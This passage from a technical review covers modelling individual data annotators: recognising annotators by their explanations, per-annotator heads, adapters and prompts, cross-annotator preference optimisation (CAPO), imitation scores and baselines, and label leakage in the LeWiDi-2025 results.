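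Authorship researchers have also encountered this overlap. Wang cites a comparison of two columnists at the same newspaper who used grammatical words differently because one argued by telling stories about past events and the other by explaining. A difference in word counts can therefore reflect a difference in reasoning, and removing the difference in word counts may remove what a researcher wants to find.

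Chen and colleagues tested how much the classifier depends on obvious markers. They fitted a linear model that predicts an embedding from the counted features, then subtracted its prediction from each embedding. Using embeddings averaged over 20 explanations, the classifier identified the VariErr annotators 98% of the time, both before this step and after they removed length, punctuation, quotation, first-person use and simple connecting words. Also removing modal verbs, hedges and overlap with the item made no difference.

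The counted features alone don't account for the classifier's success. What remains after subtracting them may still include style as well as reasoning, because the subtraction can miss unlisted phrases, such as "no info about", and markers with nonlinear effects. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret the classifier as detecting a mixture of writing and reasoning habits.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) offers more direct evidence about reasoning. It sorts explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI by the type of reasoning they use, and compares four annotators in each dataset on items they all explained. The annotators favoured different types, and one spread their explanations across the types more evenly than others. An annotator's favourite phrases can't easily explain this result, because the categories describe the argument rather than its wording. The labels they chose could explain some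 of it, however, since someone who often answers neutral will give more reasons about missing information. The most informative comparison is therefore between annotators who chose the same label.

Another habit to look for is which part of a statement an annotator judges. In the pundit item, the first two annotators considered whether Stephanopoulos has a large following, while the other two considered whether his stance is the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found that annotators answered different questions in this way on 28 of their 122 items. An annotator who regularly focuses on the stated cause and ignores the main claim has a habit of reasoning, whatever wording they use.

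Rewriting the explanations could help separate the two kinds of habit. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, paraphrasing texts to change their style but not their content made it much harder to match them to their authors. A researcher could ask a language model to rewrite every VariErr explanation in the same plain style and then run the classifier again. If the classifier could still identify the annotators, they would differ in more than wording. The rewriting would have to preserve words such as "could" and "unclear" wherever the argument depends on them.

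### The paraphrase annotators

The annotators of Par, the dataset of question pairs, were much easier to recognise. On average, authorship accounted for 12.9% of the variation in a counted feature, over three times as much as in VariErr. After removing the item's direction, Chen and colleagues identified the author of a single explanation 87.5% of the time. Averaging three explanations raised this to 96.4%, a level that required 50 explanations in VariErr, and averaging ten was enough to reach 100%.

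Scoring habits probably explain part of this. On Par's 11-point scale, any two annotators' scores differed by 1.5 to 4.2 points on average. One annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs, while another gave high scores to 79%. The embedded text included the score, so the classifier could use these tendencies without learning anything from the explanation.

These two annotators were also the easiest to recognise, at 95% and 90%. More than half of the classifier's errors were confusions between the other two. But the low scorer also wrote distinctively short and formulaic explanations, such as "different topics", and the high scorer used distinctive expressions such as "boilerplate template" and a "common_phrase" tag. Using the counted features, which leave out the score, the classifier still identified the author 76.7% of the time, so scores can't be the whole explanation. A classifier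 trained only on scores would show how much they contribute.

### What four annotators can show

With four people, a classifier needs only a few differences to tell everyone apart. D's brevity is enough to distinguish D from A, but among 500 annotators there would be dozens of people just as brief. In one authorship study that Wang reviews, a method based on three-character sequences identified the right author about 80% of the time with two candidates and 11% of the time with 145. A newer neural model was more accurate, but its accuracy still fell from 91% with ten candidates to 72% with 250.

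Larger groups would probably require more text from each person. At an average of 13 words each, 50 explanations come to about 650 words. That is plenty by the standard of a German benchmark in Wang's survey, where the accuracy score for judging whether two texts share an author rose from 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900, but far less than the roughly 5,000 words that one study of novels needed to identify English authors reliably. Explanations of shared items may need less text than novels because everyone has the same task and format, but testing this would require larger datasets. For the four VariErr annotators, 50 explanations are enough to link an unnamed set of answers to its author, so privacy is a concern even when names are removed.

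Four people are also too few to show how much annotators vary in general, and VariErr's annotators may be unusually alike because three of them studied the same subject. Annotators had recognisable habits in both datasets, but the strength of those habits differed so much between the two that neither result can be used to predict how strong they would be in a third group.

These experiments also don't show how long the habits last. Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on new items, but the explanations all came from the same round of annotation. There is some evidence that individual wording persists. In a study cited by Wang, 18 people summarised the same text twice, 30 days apart, and everyone reused at least one short string of characters that nobody else had written. But annotators in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues wrote more formally after a few weeks of practice. A stronger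 test would train the classifier on annotators' first explanations and apply it to explanations the same people wrote months later for new items.

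## Training a model to judge and explain like one annotator

Recognising an annotator's explanations is easier than writing new ones or predicting the person's next label. To write explanations or predict labels as that person would, a developer has to train or prompt a model with the person's past answers and decide how much of the model different annotators should share. A fully shared model learns the task from everyone's data, but its predictions for different people tend to converge. If each person gets a separate model, it has to be trained on only a few hundred answers.

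### One output layer per annotator

In 2022, Davani and colleagues published an influential compromise in which all annotators share one network but each has a separate output layer, called a head. The shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and each head weights those numbers differently to score the possible labels. The training loss adds up the errors of all the heads, leaving out annotators who didn't label the item. A head can learn that one person takes "may" more seriously than others do, provided that h contains information about the word.

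Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, adapted this design for four datasets on hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensiveness, using BERT, an older language model often used for classification. A vote among the heads scored between 0.41 and 0.77 against the majority labels. BERT with a single head scored between 0.47 and 0.88 and did better on every dataset. This comparison favours the single head because it doesn't measure how well each of the other heads predicted its own annotator, but some of the gaps are large enough to matter anyway.

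The gap was widest on the offensiveness data, where more than 800 annotators had labelled an average of 66 tweets each, and some had labelled only one. Since h contained 768 numbers, even a head for a yes/no question had at least 768 weights to learn. The misogyny data should have suited the method much better because the same three people, a self-described conservative man, liberal woman and moderate woman, had labelled every tweet. But it had only 657 training tweets, while Davani and colleagues had used datasets of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 items. Vitsakis and colleagues also suspected that the heads were pulling the shared network in conflicting directions, because the total error stayed fairly steady during training while the errors of individual heads fluctuated widely.

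Giving each annotator a separate head becomes impractical with very large groups. Belay and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators, which would require more than 8,000 heads, most of them trained on hardly any data.

### A few numbers per annotator

A cheaper option is to give each annotator a short list of numbers, an annotator embedding, and let everyone share the output layer. The classifier by Sarumi and colleagues learns 64 numbers for each person. It joins them to the text's numbers h and to a third list, m, that encodes the person's age, gender, nationality and education:

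z = [h; u; m]

How much this can express depends on what comes next. If the output layer only adds up weighted inputs, the score for a label is

score = w₁ · h + w₂ · u + w₃ · m

The last two terms are the same for every item, so the model can represent an annotator's general leaning towards "neutral" but not a tendency to read "may" differently from other people. To represent that tendency, the model needs further layers in which the effect of u depends on h, and it has to learn those interactions from the data.

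*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses each annotator's list of numbers, called a query, to shape how the model processes an image or video. The model divides a photograph into patches, and the query determines how much weight each patch gets. The model can thus summarize the same street scene differently for two annotators, giving most weight to the people for one and to the buildings for the other. Before weighting the patches, the model shares information among all annotators' queries, so it can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for others with similar habits. Each annotator also has a separate small classifier at the end.

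The team tested the system on 10 people who rated 4,300 street photographs for qualities such as happiness and safety, and on 13 people who identified emotions in film and television clips. It predicted an individual's answer correctly 58% to 64% of the time for the photographs, depending on the quality being rated, and 84% for the clips. The best of three rival methods reached 52% to 59% for the photographs and 80% for the clips. Removing the exchange between queries lowered accuracy on the clips from 84% to 73%, and replacing the separate classifiers with one for everyone lowered it to 61%.

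Sharing across annotators should help most when labels are scarce. When Zhang, Lian and colleagues removed 40% of the annotations at random, their method's accuracy on the clips dropped from 84% to 66%. The accuracy of a method that fits a separate distribution to each annotator dropped from 79% to 58%.

The model was right at least 92% of the time for the ten people who had each labelled about 1,000 clips, but only 40% to 61% of the time for the three who had each labelled more than 5,000. It is hard to explain why the model was less accurate for the people with more data. The average of 84% falls between the two groups and doesn't match the accuracy for any one person.

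The patch weights also produce a map of which parts of the image the model weighted most heavily for each annotator, which the team presents as a way to understand why people disagree. In one photograph, the maps for five annotators centre on a dog, and all five gave the scene the top rating for healthiness. The map for annotator 9 doesn't centre on the dog, and the model predicted a low rating of 1, but annotator 9 had also given the top rating. The map explains the model's prediction but isn't a record of what the annotator noticed.

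### Past answers in the prompt

Large language models can do without the learned numbers, because a person's past answers can go into the prompt as in-context examples. The two best systems in the LeWiDi-2025 competition for predicting individual labels did this. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised it, the winner, Opt-ICL, puts as many of the annotator's answers into the prompt as will fit. It also fine-tunes the model beforehand, first on more than 40 other datasets with disagreeing annotators and then on each dataset in the competition. The runner-up, DeMeVa, uses only ten examples per annotator but selects them carefully. Choosing examples that cover the person's different labels gave more consistent results than choosing them at random or by similarity to the new item.

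The table compares these systems with two smaller fine-tuned models and with a baseline that always gives the most frequent label. Lower numbers are better.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (BERT) | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster (RoBERTa) | 0.311 | 0.213 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
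| Most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

For irony, the score is roughly the share of wrong answers. The winner was wrong about 29% of the time and the baseline 32%, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suspect that this dataset was difficult because it had so many annotators (506). For sarcasm and paraphrase, the score is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's real one, as a share of the scale. On the six-point sarcasm scale, the winner missed by about 0.8 points and the baseline by about 1.2.

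The much larger gain for sarcasm is surprising, because those raters had each given far fewer answers than the irony annotators. The design of the sarcasm data may explain part of the difference. Each outside rater saw only one author's replies, so a rater's past answers also reflect how sarcastic that author tends to be. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it gives everyone the same label. A baseline that predicted each person's most common rating would show how much of the gain comes just from knowing who rates high and who rates low.

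The BERT model twinhter won on paraphrase and NLI, the two datasets with four annotators and written reasons. Like Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, it used those reasons as input. A reason often reveals the label, so predicting an annotator's label for an item is much easier if the input includes their reason for that item. The low errors in the last two columns are therefore harder to interpret than those for irony and sarcasm.

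Individual predictions were also useful for predicting the group. In the competition's other task, predicting the distribution of labels, the three best teams all calculated the distribution from their predictions for each annotator.

### Past answers or demographics

Demographic details such as age, gender or nationality seem to be a poor substitute for an annotator's past answers. In ablation tests of Opt-ICL, examples of those answers brought large gains on every dataset, while demographic details made almost no difference. Similarly, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning improved models given annotators' demographic details, but mostly because the models learned how particular individuals answered.

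People of the same age and gender judge irony in many different ways, but a few dozen of an annotator's past answers show directly whether that person finds irony everywhere or almost nowhere.

Demographic details did help some teams with smaller models. McMaster's RoBERTa model improved when given them, especially nationality and ethnicity, and the twinhter team found that they helped most on datasets with few annotators. These models can process only a few hundred words at a time, which leaves no room for a long list of an annotator's past answers, so any other information about the annotator is more useful.

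The demographic details may also serve to identify individual annotators, as they would for the four VariErr annotators. In the multilingual irony data, nationality probably also indicates which variety of a language a person was judging. Two other teams' findings fit the idea that the details identify individuals. One team reported that a plain code for each annotator made predictions more stable, and the other that embeddings built from a person's labelling habits often beat demographics, although the best choice depended on the score. These findings don't rule out real differences between groups, but they suggest that developers who have a person's past answers gain little by adding demographics, and that leaving them out avoids the risk of attributing a stereotype to the person.

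### Written profiles

A long list of examples takes a lot of computation to process every time, and a reader can't easily tell what the model learns from it. In 2025, Sorensen and colleagues proposed value profiles as a compact alternative. A value profile is a short text describing what a person cares about when judging. Chen and colleagues tried this on VariErr and the paraphrase data. They gave a model 50 of an annotator's answers with reasons and asked it to summarise the person's label preferences, criteria, use of evidence, wording and handling of uncertainty. They then put the profile in the prompt, either alone or with the 50 examples.

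The profiles helped little by themselves. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted 47.2% of VariErr labels correctly with no information about the annotator, 49.2% with a profile, 53.5% with 50 examples, and 54.5% with both. On the paraphrase data, it predicted exact scores slightly less accurately with a profile alone than with no information. The profiles may have been poor because the small model also had to write them. A summary such as "strict about missing evidence" also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, while the examples show this.

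More examples didn't reliably help on VariErr. With a profile and three examples, Qwen3-4B was right 56% of the time, slightly more often than with a profile and 50 examples. Results for a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, varied even more. When it was given a profile and three examples, a classifier assigned its output to the intended annotator with an average probability of 0.61, which fell to 0.07 with five examples and rose to 0.50 with ten. Testing only one prompt size could therefore mislead a developer. On the paraphrase data, where annotators' habits are more distinct, longer prompts generally made the imitation easier to recognise.

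### Generating the reason as well

An annotator-specific model that explains its labels has to connect each label to its explanation, and Sarumi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In both, their classifier first predicts the annotator's label from z, and then a second model, Flan-T5, writes the explanation.

In the post-hoc version, the two models are connected only by text. Flan-T5 receives the item, a description of the annotator's background, a special code for that annotator and, at prediction time, the classifier's probability for each label. The developer can inspect everything that passes between the models and replace either one. But three probabilities carry little information about why an annotator would choose a label. Two people might both be 80% likely to answer neutral, one because a detail is missing and the other because a word is ambiguous, and the classifier's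 output would be the same. Flan-T5 has to infer the difference from the annotator's code and background.

The bridge version passes all of z to Flan-T5. A small network converts z into a series of embeddings, which are placed before the prompt in Flan-T5's input. The explanation can therefore draw on more of what the classifier has learned about the annotator. Training updates the small network and Flan-T5 but not the classifier. However, it rewards Flan-T5 for reproducing what the annotator wrote, and nothing checks whether the explanation reflects how the classifier chose the label.

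Chen and colleagues instead used a single language model to produce both outputs. Their model writes the label first and then the reason, so each word of the reason can depend on the label.

### One adapter per annotator

For each of the four annotators in each dataset, they fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter on that person's answers. The VariErr annotators had between 251 and 282 answers for training, and the paraphrase annotators had 300. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the usual one for language models:

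loss = −Σ log π(z | x)

Here x is the item, z is the annotator's label and reason written out as text, and π(z | x) is the probability the model gives to that text. The sum runs over the annotator's training items. Because the adapter represents the annotator, the prompt doesn't have to name them.

This loss counts every word of the answer, and the reason is much longer than the one-word label, so most of the training signal is about how the annotator explains. This may help explain why these models learn an annotator's way of writing more readily than their labels. That imbalance isn't necessarily a flaw, since the reason also shows how the annotator judges.

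### Learning from other annotators' answers

Fine-tuning shows the model what annotator A wrote, but not which parts distinguish A from the other annotators. If all four annotators would have mentioned the missing price, learning to mention it doesn't make the model more like A in particular. Chen and colleagues' method, cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO), addresses this by using direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer A's answer over another annotator's answer to the same item.

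Training continues from A's fine-tuned adapter, and a frozen copy of that adapter serves as the reference. For any answer z, let

r(z) = log π(z | x) − log π_ref(z | x)

This is positive if the model now gives the answer a higher probability than the frozen copy does, and negative if it gives a lower one. With A's answer as z⁺ and the other annotator's as z⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

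where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a given difference counts. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training r(z⁺) is 2 and r(z⁻) is −1. A's answer is now e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as before, and the other answer is about 0.37 times as probable. The bracket is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss has fallen to about 0.55.

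The loss depends only on the difference between r(z⁺) and r(z⁻). If both answers had become 7.4 times as probable, the loss would still be 0.69, because the model would have learned nothing about what distinguishes A. The loss would also be 0.55 if r(z⁺) were −1 and r(z⁻) were −4, even though A's own answer would have become less probable than before. The loss would have fallen only because the other annotator's answer became less probable by a larger factor. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is getting better at producing what A would write.

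Rejecting an answer means that A would be less likely to give it, not that it is wrong. The same answer would be the preferred one when training the other annotator's adapter.

On VariErr, Chen and colleagues pair two annotators' answers only if they have the same label. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning that one annotator often says "neutral" and the other often says "contradiction", without learning as much about how the first annotator explains. On the 11-point paraphrase scale, exact matches are too rare, so they allow the labels to differ by one point.

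In the newspaper item discussed earlier, annotators 1 and 3 both answered neutral, so under this rule their answers could form a pair. But their reasons are so similar that the pair would teach the model to reject something annotator 1 could easily have written. Annotators 2 and 4 each chose a label that nobody else chose, so the item yields no pair for either of them. The model therefore can't learn anything through CAPO from items on which a person disagrees with everyone else, although it can learn from them in the earlier fine-tuning.

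### What fine-tuning and CAPO improved

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 100 test items per dataset, with four annotators each. A classifier trained on the annotators' real answers took the model's outputs in groups of 20, and "Recognised" is the average probability it gave to the intended annotator. Guessing would give 0.25.

| Method | VariErr: correct label | VariErr: recognised | Paraphrase: exact score | Paraphrase: recognised |
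|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.472 | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.248 |
| Profile | 0.492 | 0.234 | 0.278 | 0.649 |
| 50 examples | 0.535 | 0.344 | 0.407 | 0.809 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.947 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 0.638 | 0.845 | 0.450 | 0.929 |
| CAPO | 0.627 | 0.867 | 0.455 | 0.964 |

Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference on VariErr. On the paraphrase data, a model prompted with a profile and examples was as recognisable as the fine-tuned model, though its scores were less accurate.

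CAPO made the outputs slightly easier to recognise than fine-tuning did on both datasets, but label accuracy on VariErr fell from 0.638 to 0.627. That is a difference of about four answers in 400, too small to show that CAPO did any harm. CAPO's pairs share a label, so there was little reason to expect better labels. When Chen and colleagues resampled the test items, the gain in recognisability held up on the paraphrase data. VariErr also showed a gain, but the ranges of plausible values for fine-tuning and CAPO overlapped widely.

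They also showed another language model a single output alongside the four annotators' real answers to the same item, and asked which answer the output most resembled. On VariErr, that model picked the intended annotator for 30% of the fine-tuned model's outputs and 33% of CAPO's, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the paraphrase data, the figures were 51% and 56%.

One example shows how CAPO can change a model's explanations. The premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis adds that the speaker truly thinks a prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that the context doesn't specify what shows it. The fine-tuned model wrote that both sentences suggest history repeats itself, which misses the objection. After CAPO, the model wrote that the context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. It had learned to point out unsupported details,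 as the annotator does, but it picked a different detail.

When Chen and colleagues loosened the rules for choosing pairs on VariErr to allow any combination of labels, the recognition score for Qwen3-4B rose further, from 0.867 to 0.918, but label accuracy fell from 0.627 to 0.575. The model probably learned to exaggerate how the target annotator differs from the others. With Llama-3.2-3B, recognition also rose but accuracy hardly changed, so the trade-off depends on the model.

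The results for Llama-3.2-3B also show why recognisability should not be treated as a measure of judgement. After fine-tuning, the model's outputs on VariErr scored 0.909 for recognition, but only 51% of its labels were correct. About half of the answers in VariErr are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been about as accurate.

### Larger models without fine-tuning

Small models are worse at inferring someone's habits from a prompt. To check how much this matters, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompting experiments with two much larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

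With a profile and 50 examples, Qwen3-235B predicted 65.5% of the VariErr labels correctly, more than any of the fine-tuned small models. But its outputs were much less recognisable (0.542, against 0.867 for CAPO on Qwen3-4B). The larger model seems to have been better at NLI but not at sounding like a particular annotator. Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate (61.0%), but its outputs were more recognisable (0.725). On the paraphrase data, both large models' outputs were about as recognisable as those of the fine-tuned models. Qwen3-235B also came closer to the annotators' scores on average, although it gave the exact score less often than CAPO did.

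A strong model with examples in the prompt may therefore be enough for someone who needs only labels. Both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so prompting may now work better than these figures suggest. The experiments also lack an obvious comparison with large models fine-tuned on individual annotators.

### Sharing weights between annotators

When each annotator has a separate adapter, no adapter learns from the other annotators' data. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained one adapter on everyone's answers, using prompts that named the annotator to imitate, for example "Annotator_2".

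| Model and adapter | VariErr: correct label | VariErr: recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared | 0.632 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-4B, separate | 0.638 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shared | 0.575 | 0.256 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, separate | 0.512 | 0.909 |

The shared adapter made little use of the code, so its outputs for different annotators were hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues think it learned an average way of answering because every annotator's data adjusted the same weights and the code was a weak signal. They take the result as support for separate adapters.

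In the same table, however, the shared adapter predicted labels as accurately as the separate ones with Qwen3-4B and clearly more accurately with Llama-3.2-3B, presumably because it had four times as much training data. VariErr therefore provides no evidence that a personal adapter predicts a person's labels better than a model trained on everyone's data. On the paraphrase data, where people use the scale very differently, separate adapters gave more accurate scores with both models, though only slightly with Qwen3-4B.

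QuMAB shows that a model can share components across annotators and still preserve their differences, since its accuracy fell when the team removed either the sharing or the separate classifiers. Opt-ICL shares all its weights and distinguishes people by their answers, which give far more information about them than a code does. A language model could combine these ideas, for instance with a shared adapter for the task and a much smaller one for each person. It is an open question whether this would preserve someone's way of explaining as well as a full adapter does.

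### Adding a new annotator

All these results concern annotators whose data the models were trained on. In LeWiDi-2025, every annotator in the test set also appeared in the training set, which Leonardelli and colleagues list as a limitation because real systems will have to handle new annotators.

The methods differ in how much data and training they need to imitate a new annotator. A separate head or adapter needs new training, and the adapters discussed above had at least 250 explained answers to learn from. At the pace of the VariErr annotators, a person would need 15 hours to produce 300 answers. The computing takes much less time, as fine-tuning took an average of 30 minutes per setting on a single graphics processor and CAPO took another 50. An annotator embedding is a short list of numbers, so it might need fewer answers if the new annotator resembles people the model has already seen.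 Prompting requires no training and can start with the first few answers, but it was the least stable method on VariErr.

A small amount of personal data can also make predictions worse, as Eldagla and colleagues found with new chatbot users. A sensible default is therefore to use the shared model for a newcomer and switch to personal predictions only once they do better than the shared model's on answers the developer has set aside.

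Storage also grows with each person. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights would hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the grid, so adapters for 100 people would take up more space than the grid. For a new person, Chen and colleagues suggest finding a suitable existing adapter, blending several adapters, or combining a written profile with a small amount of training, but they have not tested these ideas.

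CAPO also needs other people's answers to the same items. If people chose labels independently in the proportions found in VariErr, about 40% of the other annotators would share the target's label on a typical item, or roughly 39 people in a group of 100. Many of them would write so differently from the target that rejecting their answers would teach the model very little, and a few would write so similarly that rejecting their answers would penalise the target's own habits. Chen and colleagues propose choosing rejected answers that are moderately similar to the target's, but with only four annotators they could not test whether this works.

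## Checking whether the imitation succeeded

A developer has three things to check in a model that imitates an annotator: whether it gives the label the annotator would give, whether its reason resembles the annotator's, and whether someone who reads many of its outputs can tell whom it imitates. Chen and colleagues measured all three on VariErr, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

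| Model | Correct label | Similarity of reasons | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, profile and 50 examples | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, shared adapter | 0.632 | 0.562 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-4B, CAPO | 0.627 | 0.582 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, separate adapters | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.909 |

The shared adapter matches CAPO in predicting labels but not in recognition. The Llama adapters are the easiest to recognise but get the fewest labels right.

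The similarity column shows how close the embedding of each generated reason is to the embedding of the annotator's real reason. It barely changes from row to row because a model scores fairly well just by discussing the right sentences.

Counting shared words has the same weakness. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. In the item about history repeating itself, the fine-tuned model missed the annotator's objection and CAPO came closer to it. The annotator's reason is 10 words long, the fine-tuned model's is 11 and CAPO's is 9.

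- fine-tuned model: 2 × 6 / (10 + 11) = 0.57
- CAPO: 2 × 4 / (10 + 9) = 0.42

The worse reason gets the higher score because it repeats the phrase "that history repeats itself".

Similar reasons don't guarantee the same label either. Chen and colleagues point out that two annotators may both notice how many words a premise and hypothesis share, but one considers this enough for entailment while the other chooses neutral because one detail lacks support.

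### The imitation score

Recognition needs a reference point, because the classifier isn't certain even about the annotators' real answers. Chen and colleagues therefore define an imitation score for each annotator:

imitation score = (T − O) / (H − O)

T, O and H are average probabilities that the classifier gives to annotator A. T is for outputs that imitate A, O is for the same method's outputs that imitate other people, and H is for A's real answers. If T is 0.85, O is 0.05 and H is 0.95, the score is (0.85 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.89. A score of 0 means the outputs for A look no more like A than the outputs for other people do. Qwen3-4B with only a written profile averaged −0.35 on VariErr, so its outputs for an annotator tended to look less like that annotator than its outputs for other annotators did.

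A score above 1 means the classifier recognises the imitation more easily than it recognises the person. With T at 0.98, the example gives 0.93 / 0.90 = 1.03. An annotator who usually hedges will sometimes give a flat verdict. A model that hedges every time is easier to recognise but less like the person, so a developer should aim for a score of 1 rather than the highest possible score.

None of the averages in Chen and colleagues' main results exceeds 1, but the highest, 0.995 for CAPO with Llama-3.2-3B on the paraphrase data, may already involve some exaggeration. Compared with fine-tuning alone, CAPO raised recognition from 0.963 to 0.985, but features such as length and hedging moved further from the annotators' real habits, with the gap growing from 0.118 to 0.187 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

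Averaging the imitation score over annotators can also mislead. With a profile and 50 examples, Llama-3.2-3B's recognition on VariErr was 0.260, about what guessing would give, yet its average imitation score was 0.432. This could happen if the classifier attributed nearly everything the model wrote to one annotator. For that person, T might be 0.99, O 0.90 and H 0.95, giving an imitation score of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. Even if the other three annotators score 0, the average is 0.45. Reporting T, O and H for each annotator would make such cases visible.

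The classifier that produced the final scores had also trained on the annotators' real answers to the test items. The imitating models never saw those answers, but the classifier's score for real human answers is a less trustworthy reference as a result. It gave the right annotator an average probability of 0.951 for real test answers, compared with 0.889 for a classifier trained only on the training items. When scored by the classifier trained only on the training items, CAPO still beat fine-tuning on VariErr, by 0.823 to 0.805 for Qwen3-4B. But Chen and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to choose which version of the CAPO model to keep, so this comparison slightly favours CAPO.

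### Many outputs or just one

CAPO's recognition score of 0.867 with Qwen3-4B is for groups of 20 outputs. When a language model had to match a single output to one of the four annotators' answers, it was right 32.8% of the time (about 131 of 400 outputs), compared with 25% for guessing.

The classifier has learned each annotator's habits from hundreds of answers and judges 20 outputs averaged together, while the language model has only four answers to go on, two of which may be nearly identical. Someone who reads one generated explanation at a time has about as little information as the language model, so the lower figure is the better guide to what they will notice.

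Reordering the four candidates also changed the language model's accuracy by one to eight percentage points, while CAPO's lead over fine-tuning in the original order was about three points. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test in four orders. CAPO did at least as well as fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons. On VariErr with Llama-3.2-3B, it led by an average of 4.75 points, with a plausible range of 2.25 to 7.5.

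They also had two people rate outputs for 50 VariErr samples. The raters considered whether each explanation was coherent, fitted the item, was compatible with the annotator's real explanation and resembled that annotator's style and perspective. Both ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting third, with 82.8% agreement. These ratings provide support that doesn't depend on the classifier, but two raters and 50 samples can't show how large the differences are. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who know the annotator could provide a stronger test, with the annotator's consent. An even more direct test would be to mix generated reasons with the annotator's own and ask the annotator which ones they accept, much as VariErr's second round did.

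### Four baselines for label accuracy

A label accuracy of 60% means little until a developer knows what simpler methods achieve. A claim to have imitated someone's judgement should survive four comparisons:

1. The group's answer, as a model trained on everyone's labels would predict it.
2. The person's own most frequent answer. Someone who answers "neutral" 60 times in 100 is predictable 60% of the time without reading a single item.
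3. Examples from a different person, since any examples may help a model understand the task.
4. The person's self-agreement, which gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy any model could reach.

PersonaJudge is a good case to try them on. He and colleagues set aside 60 of each annotator's 100 judgements for testing and drew examples from the other 40. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference at all and then, if so, for which response. The team tried four language models with one, two, four or eight examples, and varied what each example contained. Their results give average accuracies for each kind of example:

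| Content of each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgement only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgement, spoken reasons and interface logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgement and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| No examples (unpersonalised judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |

The best of many settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons, beat the unpersonalised judge by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, but the average gains from examples with spoken reasons were 5.3 and 4.1 points, respectively.

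PersonaJudge passes the third comparison, since examples from a different person helped far less. Its evidence on the first comparison is weaker, because the unpersonalised judge was given no labels from the other annotators and so is easier to beat than a model trained to predict the group.

PersonaJudge fails the second comparison, because it was no more accurate than always giving the person's own most frequent answer. The choice of examples may be partly responsible. When the model predicted whether someone would have a preference, its prompt contained equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples wherever possible. A person who answers "neutral" 70% of the time therefore looked much like one who does so 20% of the time, and the model never learned which answer the person gives most often, which is all the baseline uses.

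How often an annotator answers "neutral" is also the most stable trait the study found. Among people who did both tasks, the frequency of "neutral" answers had a correlation of 0.73 between tasks, while the accuracy of the imitation had a correlation of only 0.18. Annotators who often answered "neutral" were the hardest to imitate. On helpfulness, the correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89, and accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66%. It would be easy to try including each person's usual proportions of answers in the prompt.

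He and colleagues also looked at the 20–23% of items on which an annotator departed from the group. A perfect model of the group gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge gave the person's exact answer about 36% of the time, but picking one of the three answers at random would be right 33% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the models can predict how someone will dissent.

The fourth comparison isn't possible without repeated judgements, so an accuracy of 50% could be far below or fairly close to the maximum that these annotators' consistency allows.

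### When a reason gives away the label

All these comparisons assume that the model was given nothing the person wrote about the test item. If the input includes annotator 2's remark that the newspaper premise has cents and not dollars, a model can answer "contradiction" without having learned anything about annotator 2. In real use there would be no such remark, because the model is meant to predict judgements the person hasn't made.

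*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) describes the BERT model that won on the NLI and paraphrase datasets. For both, the model's input is the item followed by the annotator's own explanation. The paper mentions no different input for test items, so the input apparently included the annotator's reason for the answer the model had to predict. The model easily beat the most-frequent-label baseline on NLI, with an error of 0.124 against 0.345, but not on irony, where annotators gave no reasons.

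Nguyen and Dang credit the strong results to the small number of annotators and the richer information about them. Leaked labels would explain the results at least as well. Even a much simpler model based on word frequencies cut the NLI error to 0.24 when its input included the explanations.

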